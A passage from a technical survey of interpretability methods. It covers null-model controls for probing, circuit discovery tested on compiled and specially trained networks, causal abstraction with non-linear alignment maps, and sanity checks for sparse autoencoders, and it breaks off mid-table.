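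This argument needs both numbers because selectivity rises whenever a layer makes words harder to identify, even if the layer encodes no more grammatical information. Selectivity alone therefore cannot rank layers, and the second layer's higher selectivity does not prove that it represents parts of speech better than the first.

Other probing studies had similar trouble separating trained from untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that the two gave almost the same part-of-speech accuracy, and that trained networks did clearly better only when the probe had less training data. Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports part-of-speech accuracy of 97.7% for the first layer of a trained network and 96.8% for a random one. The gap was larger for identifying the type of a phrase, at 86.0% against 81.4%.

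Voita and Titov addressed this by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe that predicts them, so a representation scores worse if it needs a more complicated probe. In one version, training prunes the units that the probe does not need. On the part-of-speech task, the probe kept 214 of its 512 hidden units for the trained network's first layer and 278 for the random network's. The difference was smaller at the second layer, where the probe kept 261 units for the trained network and 276 for the random one.

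### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time, which tested many voxels (small volumes of the brain image) without correcting for their number, found some that significantly predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

Méloux and colleagues draw the analogy with interpretability in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They define a dead salmon narrowly, as a case in which a complete analysis still returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Besides collecting cases from other studies, they built a small one with BERT, a 2018 language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At various layers,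 some principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a correction for multiple testing would probably remove the correlations, but it would not remove the probe's above-chance accuracy. The analogy with the salmon is imperfect here, because the salmon's brain had no access to the content of the photographs, whereas a random network does process the text and its activations depend on whether a review contains "awful" or "superb". The probe therefore finds real information, but it would be a mistake to attribute this information to the network's training. Comparing the probe's accuracy with chance cannot reveal this mistake, because a probe on an untrained network also beats chance.

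### A p-value from randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with randomised versions of itself. The researcher chooses a score, such as probe accuracy, and applies the whole method to the trained network. She then repeats it on B randomised networks, training a new probe each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

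If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The reasoning is the same as for the exposure of a canary absent from the training text. If the trained network were just another random draw, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks. Counting the observed score in the formula prevents a p-value of zero and keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen threshold for any B.

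The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With B = 20 the minimum is 1/21, or 0.048, and with B = 100 it is 1/101, or 0.0099. This matters when a researcher tests many layers. BERT-base has 12, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p to be below about 0.0042. Meeting that requirement would take at least 239 random networks.

### Sentiment, parts of speech and geography

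Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 randomised networks and ten-fold cross-validation. The probe trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, and this repeats until each tenth has been held out once.

One experiment tested for sentiment by averaging BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and training a linear probe at every layer. The probes on the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They did not differ significantly from probes on the randomised networks at any layer, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. A study that compared the probes only with random guessing would have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer.

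This negative result doesn't rule out a small advantage, because an accuracy of, say, 75% on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A positive control, such as a BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, would have shown how large an advantage the test could detect. The averaging may also matter because it discards word order, which phrases like "not good" depend on.

The part-of-speech probe was a logistic regression on the activations of single tokens, trained and tested on 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, an annotated collection of news text. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only these layers remained significantly better when compared with the random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

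The third experiment revisited a claim about "world models" by Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2024 that linear probes can predict the locations of places from a language model's activations. Méloux and colleagues ran Pythia-160m on the same dataset of place names, averaged the activations over the tokens of each name, and trained a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights) to predict latitude and longitude. In this experiment they randomised only the transformer blocks (the layers that process words in context) and kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before any processing).

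The score was R², the share of variation in the coordinates that the probe explains. Probes on the embeddings alone scored about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above random guessing. After the embeddings passed through random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the advantage was about 25 standard deviations.

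That figure makes the advantage look bigger than it is. It divides the gain in R² by the spread among random networks, and random networks of the same design score so similarly that even a modest gain can equal many standard deviations. The finding supports the claim that Pythia's blocks add some geographical structure, but most of what the probe reads is already in the embeddings. Since the embeddings are learned in training, the model did learn geography, but largely as facts attached to the tokens in each name.

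Méloux and colleagues caution that a layer can fail this test and still contain the information being probed for. BERT's early and late layers contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the random networks have it too. The test measures what the trained network adds to that. For contrast, they suggest a task whose answer a linear probe cannot read from the tokens, because a random network should then give the probe little useful information.

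### What each null model isolates

Random weights are only one way to build a null model, and each alternative removes something different.

| Null model | What it destroys | What a score above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between activations and labels | The activations carry some information about the property |
| One random label per word type | The link between labels and grammar or meaning | The probe does more than memorise words |
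| All weights random | Everything the network learned | Training made the property easier to read |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | What the network learned about processing context | The blocks add something to the embeddings |
| Rotated activations | The alignment of activations with particular neurons | The finding depends on those neurons or axes |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned after that point | Later training contributed to the property |

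Shuffled labels and control tasks are easy to confuse. If a researcher shuffles labels across all tokens, the same word gets different labels in different places, and a probe learns nothing that helps on new sentences. Its score stays close to chance, which makes this null easy to beat. Shuffling can reveal a leak between training and test data, but not whether the true labels can be predicted from the input alone. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so a probe that memorises words can score above 90%.

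Randomly rotating the activations is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe. A random orthogonal transformation turns all activation vectors together, leaving their lengths and the angles between them unchanged. A ridge regression can turn its weights in the same way and make exactly the same predictions, so every null score would equal the observed one, and p would be 1 however much the layer had learned. This null suits claims about single neurons, because rotation mixes the activations of different neurons.

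A partly trained checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training, is not a pure negative control because it may already contain the effect. If it scores as well as the finished network, the property may have appeared early in training. Researchers can also reinitialise a single block to test whether the result depends on what that block learned. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which null they used, since passing one is weak evidence of passing the others.

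### Objections and replies

The most fundamental objection to control tasks came a year after Hewitt and Liang's paper. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, deny that there is any difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it. They take the purpose of probing to be an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

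where T is the tag, R is the representation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's average loss can never be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, shrinking a probe to make it selective only makes the estimate worse.

Their argument is also a problem for probing in general. A network computes its activations from the sentence, and computation cannot add information about the tags, so BERT's activations cannot contain more information about grammar than the raw text does.

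Pimentel and colleagues use a control function, which strips the context from a representation and leaves only the word. They call the extra information in the full representation the "gain". BERT's estimate for parts of speech exceeded the control's in only five of 11 languages. Its estimate for grammatical relations between words was higher than the control's in all 11, by at most 12%. They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative probing task, which agrees with the high scores of untrained networks.

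In his doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, Hewitt (2024) replies that mutual information is the wrong target. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but a reader without the key can't use it. A network can be useful because it makes a property easier to extract, which mutual information doesn't measure. The results of Pimentel and colleagues fit this reply. In theory, a representation of a word in context contains at least as much information as the word alone, yet in six languages their probes failed to show any gain. The amount of information a real probe can extract evidently differs from the amount the activations contain.

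Hewitt replaces mutual information with "V-information", which measures how far a chosen family of probes, V, can reduce uncertainty about a property. The researcher's choice of family is a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, for example linearly. He concedes that control tasks only prove that complex probes are a problem, and that these tasks are not a foundation for probing as a whole.

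He also identifies a flaw in subtracting a baseline score. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only where the word alone leaves them open, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Such ambiguity is fairly rare, so the layer would score below plain word vectors and seem to have learned nothing. Conditional probing avoids this by giving the baseline to both probes:

score(baseline and layer together) − score(baseline alone).

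Applying conditional probing to ELMo answers the question that selectivity left open. Simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer still has more, but half of the difference found by subtraction came from information already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, part-of-speech information that is missing from the embeddings persists into much deeper layers than simple subtraction suggests.

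The same flaw could affect the test with randomised networks, because it compares total scores. A trained layer that has lost some information about word identity and gained some about context might only match a random network's score. Hewitt's method could separate these two effects, which is another reason not to treat a failed test as evidence that the layer learned nothing.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend controls even for researchers who want to estimate mutual information. They recommend choosing a probe by its performance relative to a control, not by its loss on the real task alone. They show that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent for this purpose. This result does not conflict with the ELMo comparison, in which the two controls gave different information about a layer, because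 it concerns the choice of a probe.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) raises an objection to using random networks as a control. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model's prediction. An earlier study had rejected one way of making them, guided backpropagation, because its maps looked much the same for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld point out that in a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so similar maps may both be correct. They designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something else, such as an added shape next to the digit. Guided backpropagation then gave clearly different maps for the two networks and passed the test.

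Sentiment in film reviews may be a similar case, because single words reveal much of it. If so, a tie with random networks is partly due to the task. Yona and Greenfeld also warn that the modified test may be too easy, since both methods they tried passed it and it gave no reason to prefer either.

These controls do not show whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built control datasets to test this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They started with MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must judge how the second sentence relates to the first. They kept only pairs that agree on one property, such as pairs with both sentences in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every example and cannot help with the task. According to the summary by Méloux and colleagues, probes could still extract properties that the model did not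 use, including some inherited from the word embeddings.

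## Circuit discovery tested on known circuits and on networks that cannot do the task

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so researchers use ablation to learn which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Circuit discovery does this systematically, treating the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. An edge carries the output of one node to a later one. A discovery method selects a small part of this graph as the circuit for a task. Researchers can test such a method on networks with a known circuit as positive controls and on networks that cannot do the task as negative controls.

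### How circuit discovery works

The researcher first chooses a task with a measurable score. One much-studied task is indirect-object identification, in which the model continues a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a pen to", where the correct word is "Mary". The score is the model's logit for "Mary" (its raw output for that word, before conversion to a probability) minus its logit for "John".

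She then pairs each prompt with an altered one that has a different correct answer. In this example, the altered prompt has Mary give the pen. She runs the altered prompt and stores the activations, then runs the original prompt with one node's output replaced by its stored value. If this swap, called activation patching, barely changes the score, the node contributes little to telling the two prompts apart.

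Circuit discovery methods select nodes or edges in different ways. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes every edge whose replacement changes the result by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the nodes or edges, with a penalty for keeping many of them.

The last step is to score how well the circuit reproduces the behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, define this faithfulness as

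f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the average task score, N is the whole network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If the three scores are 4, 3 and −1, the faithfulness is 4/5, or 0.8. A wrong circuit can also score close to 1, and only a network with a known circuit can reveal that error.

### Networks compiled from a program

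*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that averages values over selected positions becomes an attention head.

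One program compiled with Tracr computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr represents the program as a graph, works out which values each variable can take, translates each operation into a block, puts the blocks in order and writes the weights. It stores each variable in separate dimensions of the activations.

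The activation vectors have 14 entries: 12 for the input, one for the marks and one for the answer. One MLP layer and one attention head perform the whole computation. Two other layers do nothing and are there only because the architecture alternates attention and MLP layers. A discovery method that includes an idle layer or omits a working one is definitely wrong.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

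Compiled networks look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to follow known circuits. Of their 86 small transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers proposed for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small.

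Their method extends interchange intervention training, which first assigns each node of the known circuit to a component of the new network. An interchange intervention runs one input, the base, but gives a chosen component the activations it would have had on another input, the source. In the program that counts "x", if the base is "aaaa" and the source is "xaaa", swapping in the marks from the source should change the last answer from 0 to 1/4. Training makes the same swap in the known circuit and the new network, and penalises the new network if the outputs differ.

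This training never swaps the activations of components that have no counterpart in the known circuit, so those components can take over part of the computation unnoticed. Strict interchange intervention training also swaps the activations of an unassigned component, and penalises the network if it then gives the wrong answer for the base input. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

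Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks in detail. They trained each one until it scored 100% on two measures on held-out data. The first, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps in assigned components after which the network and the known circuit give the same output. The second, its strict version, is the share of swaps in unassigned components that leave the output unchanged.

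They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output. In 11 of the 16 networks, swapping any circuit component changed it essentially every time. No component outside the circuit changed it in more than 9% of cases. In networks trained without the strict penalty, several outside components had large effects.

The known circuits are still an imperfect answer key. In a network that returns its input, at least one component listed as part of the circuit had no effect when swapped. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside the circuit at once with their average activations, the classification networks kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens never came within 0.05 of the right answer, and came within 0.25, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1, in 84% of cases. Even the known circuit would do badly on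 this test of faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing so many components together can push a network into states it never normally enters.

### How well the methods recovered the circuits

Every discovery method can be set to keep more or fewer edges, so the comparison uses AUROC, which covers all settings. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ACDC performed best on the 16 networks. For each of the other methods, the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than a randomly chosen AUROC from that method, with ties counted as half.

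| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

An advantage of 0.54 is significant here while one of 0.56 is not, probably because the test was paired, meaning that it compared two methods on each network in turn. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but the p-values match those of a paired one. If so, ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing on edges is slight but fairly consistent. Attribution patching with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points to get a better estimate. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.10 from 16 networks does not establish that.

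An earlier comparison had found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but it relied mostly on circuits that researchers had identified by hand in natural models. Such circuits are a doubtful standard for judging discovery methods. When Gupta and colleagues swapped components in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, swapping those in the published circuit changed the output in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for those outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Swapping the first MLP layer changed the output in 99.9% of cases, but the original study did not examine that layer and the benchmark's reference circuit left it out.

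If a method disagrees with a hand-made answer key, either could be wrong. A miss on a network trained to follow a known circuit counts against the method, to the extent that the key is sound. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method that fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on large language models. Their own findings make this less certain for edge attribution patching. The trained networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until both accuracy measures reached 100%, and a method that relies on gradients may do better on an ordinary network. The good results with integrated gradients fit this explanation. After a miss, a researcher needs to find the cause and check whether ordinary networks share it.

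### Testing the circuits claimed in natural models

Known circuits can also validate tests of individual circuits, which researchers can then apply where no answer key exists. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote three strict tests for the idea that a small subnetwork carries out each task:

- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit should score higher than the whole network about half the time. It fails if the data show that the share differs from one half by more than 0.1.
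- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the whole network's scores. Any dependence means that some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To see what an irrelevant edge looks like, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. Removing a real edge should cause a larger change than at least 90% of these removals, and the test corrects for the number of edges.

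They applied the tests to two compiled circuits from Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a sequence | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" tokens | Compiled | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue a repeated sequence) | Small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
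| Docstring (next variable name in Python documentation) | Small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (complete a year with a later one) | GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, so the strict tests do not reject all circuits. But a circuit also passes when the data are too weak to show that it falls short of the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a flawed circuit. Testing a compiled circuit with one edge removed would help measure this. The equivalence test also counts only which of the two scores is higher, so a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass it.

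Although the indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed, they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network. Both also contain many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's with little loss of faithfulness.

Another result casts doubt on judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes. For both tasks in GPT-2 small, replacing the entire network's activations with those from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros as replacements. A circuit's measured importance therefore depends partly on the replacement values.

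### Comparing methods on larger models

MIB extends the comparison of discovery methods to larger models and harder tasks. It covers four naturally trained models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. Mueller and colleagues run each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to the whole network, and plot faithfulness against size.

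Two measures summarise the faithfulness curve because researchers use "faithful" in two senses. The area under the curve is larger when a method finds circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is smallest when the circuits behave like the whole network, including its mistakes. Some components lower the score for the correct answer, so a circuit without them may have a faithfulness of 1.2, which improves the first measure and worsens the second.

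Neither measure requires a known circuit, so neither can show that a method found the true one. MIB therefore includes a fifth model, trained as in InterpBench to identify indirect objects using a known circuit, and scores methods on it by AUROC. A private test set for the same task uses names and objects absent from the public data. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution-based and mask-learning methods were best at locating circuits.

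They also compare methods that look for a single variable of an algorithm inside a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, performed best. In both comparisons they prefer models that can do the task, because analyzing the mechanisms of one that cannot would mean little. A network that cannot do the task is therefore a natural negative control, since a method should find nothing in it.

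### Finding an algorithm in an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this for causal abstraction, the theory behind distributed alignment search. According to the theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations.

Since a variable rarely occupies a few neurons of its own, the method learns an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new vector. The researcher reserves some entries of this vector for the variable. She maps the activations for a base and a source input, copies the reserved entries from the source vector to the base vector, applies the inverse map to the edited base vector and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map to make the network's output match the algorithm's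 output after the same swap. Interchange-intervention accuracy is again the share of matches, measured on held-out pairs.

The algorithm for the indirect-object task has one variable, which records the order of the names. In "Mary and John … Mary gave it to", the order is ABAB and the answer is the second name. In "Mary and John … John gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. If the base sentence is ABAB and the source is ABBA, the swap should change the answer from the base sentence's second name to its first.

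Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction has no such limit. Sutter and colleagues prove that without it, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
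- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If different inputs always produce different activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable. If every output can be produced by some set of activations, the inverse map can write in activations that produce the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, and the network only supplies the input and outputs the result. A large probe that memorises labels misleads researchers in much the same way.

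The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally, using Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models could not do the task even after full training, and their alignment was worse after training than before. A score that is higher for a random network than for a trained one can hardly measure what the network has learned. In the test with randomised networks described in the previous section, a trained network could not outscore random networks that all score 100%.

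The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers gave almost perfect accuracy at every checkpoint, including those before that step. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training, when the model had learned more of the task.

A flexible map can also remove evidence about where a network stores a variable. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to determine whether two pairs of vectors agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, the variable for whether a pair matches was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, but this difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

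The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it. In the same three-layer network, maps for an algorithm that copies the first vector stayed at about 50% accuracy. A map trained on 1,000 examples reached 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55% on its training data. On the indirect-object task, the maps scored perfectly on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from training. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, provided that a map for a capable network passes the same test.

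### Restricting the map and what it costs

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and became nearly perfect only after full training, which is how a measure of what the model has learned should behave.

However, a linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models store some information that way, including part of the syntactic structure of sentences. A low score could therefore mean that the network does not use the algorithm or that the map cannot read its variables. The researcher has to assume that the storage is linear, which the analysis cannot test. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result more convincing but say they cannot formally justify that preference. Restricting the maps to linear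 ones also does not fully solve the original problem, because these maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that the maps learned part of the task themselves.

They advise using linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Probing researchers never settled how to make that trade-off. But some of their tools carry over to causal abstraction, where Arora and colleagues had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks in 2024.

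### Whether known circuits resemble natural ones

The positive controls in this section are compiled or specially trained networks, which may be easier to analyse than natural ones, or unusual in ways that mislead researchers. Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their networks are realistic.

Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in networks that count "x" tokens, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence from an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the strictly trained one. They also ran ACDC at various thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average activations, and recorded the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for the strictly trained networks had a correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary ones, compared with 0.57 for the compiled networks.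 Networks trained without the strict penalty had a slightly higher correlation, 0.86, though they consider this difference too small to interpret. ACDC generally found the circuits in compiled networks at least as easily as those in the trained ones.

This evidence shows that InterpBench is more realistic than Tracr, but the ordinary networks in the comparison were equally small and had learned the same single tasks. In InterpBench's own indirect-object network, swapping a typical circuit component changed the output in 99% of cases. In GPT-2 small the average was 2.8%, which suggests that natural models spread the work over many components or have backups for them. Either would make their circuits harder to find. A language model also uses the same components for many tasks. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders on their networks, because a model with one small task has too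 few features for the result to be informative.

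## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features and against partly random versions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own units from a layer's activations, whereas a circuit consists of components the network already has, such as attention heads. As with circuits, there is no known correct answer to check the learned units against. Some researchers have therefore trained SAEs on artificial data with planted features, as a positive control. As a negative control, others have fixed part of an SAE, or the whole language model whose activations it learns from, at random values and checked whether the usual scores dropped.

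### How an SAE rebuilds activations

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. This can work if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at once. An SAE tries to recover the directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x with n entries into a longer vector z with m entries, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x as well as it can:

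z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec.

W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and f sets most entries of z to zero. A latent is one entry of z together with its encoder weights and its decoder vector d. The encoder weights determine when the latent is active, and the decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If only latents 12 and 40 are active, with values 3 and 1, then x̂ is 3d₁₂ + d₄₀ + b_dec.

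In the original design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total activation of the latents. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the activations from the first few latents alone, which encourages general concepts to settle there.

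### The four usual scores

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined four scores that researchers cite as evidence that an SAE has found real features. The simplest is explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always predicting the average activation.

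For automated interpretability, a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description of what they share. A second model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second model's accuracy.

Sparse probing starts from a concept with labelled examples, such as positive sentiment. The researcher selects the k latents whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a linear probe on those latents alone. With k = 1, the probe's accuracy measures how well a single latent tracks the concept.

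Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark. The researcher encodes the activations for "Paris", replaces some of the latents with their values for "Tokyo", decodes the result and lets the model continue. A trained mask determines which latents to replace. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it preserves everything else.

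Guessing scores 0.5 on interpretability and on probing. An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5, because it fails completely at the intended change but preserves everything else. A score of 0.7 on any of these three tests is therefore only about 0.2 better than guessing or doing nothing.

### Recovering 3,200 planted features

For the positive control, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation vector was a sum of about 20 of these features with random strengths. In one setting, every feature was active with probability 0.00625. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000, evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. This imitates the long tail of rare features that SAEs find in language models.

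The SAEs were sized favorably, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. A planted feature counts as recovered if at least one decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This threshold is demanding, since the best match among 3,200 random directions would typically be about 0.35.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
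|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three failing designs still explained about 67% of the variance, which a researcher working on a real model might well accept as decent. TopK's near-perfect result proves that the data contained enough information to find the features, so missing information can't explain why the other designs failed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this.

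In the long-tailed setting, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though TopK found roughly five times as many features as the others. This is largely because a feature's contribution to the variance is nearly proportional to how often it is active, so the most frequent 8% of the features account for a little over half of the total. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively frequent features, and training on reconstruction error only weakly rewards learning the rest.

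We don't know the highest recovery rate possible in this setting. The rarest features appear so seldom that even an ideal method might need far more data to find them, which may partly explain why TopK recovered only 43%. Still, TopK's result shows that the other designs missed many features that could have been found.

### A second benchmark with a different ranking

Concepts in language are related, so planted features that occur independently are unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with such relations among them. Most belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its more general parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Features with the same parent exclude each other, and others tend to occur together. On average, 34 features are active at once.

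Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well each latent detects its best-matching planted feature, using the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches. Matryoshka SAEs scored highest, peaking at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it had learned to exploit the accidental overlap between features.

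Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained logistic-regression probes with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the SAEs missed some information that a linear method could extract. Because every planted feature is a linear direction by construction, the researchers conclude that the SAEs were limited by their design and training, not by the hypothesis that concepts are directions.

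However, their SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which encourages each latent to blend several features. They chose this width because SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well, and they consider blending part of the problem to solve. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues supports them, since three designs failed even with one latent available for every feature.

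The two groups disagree about which design is best. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. To measure recovery, they took the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest decoder vector, then averaged over the planted features.

| Design | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
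| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
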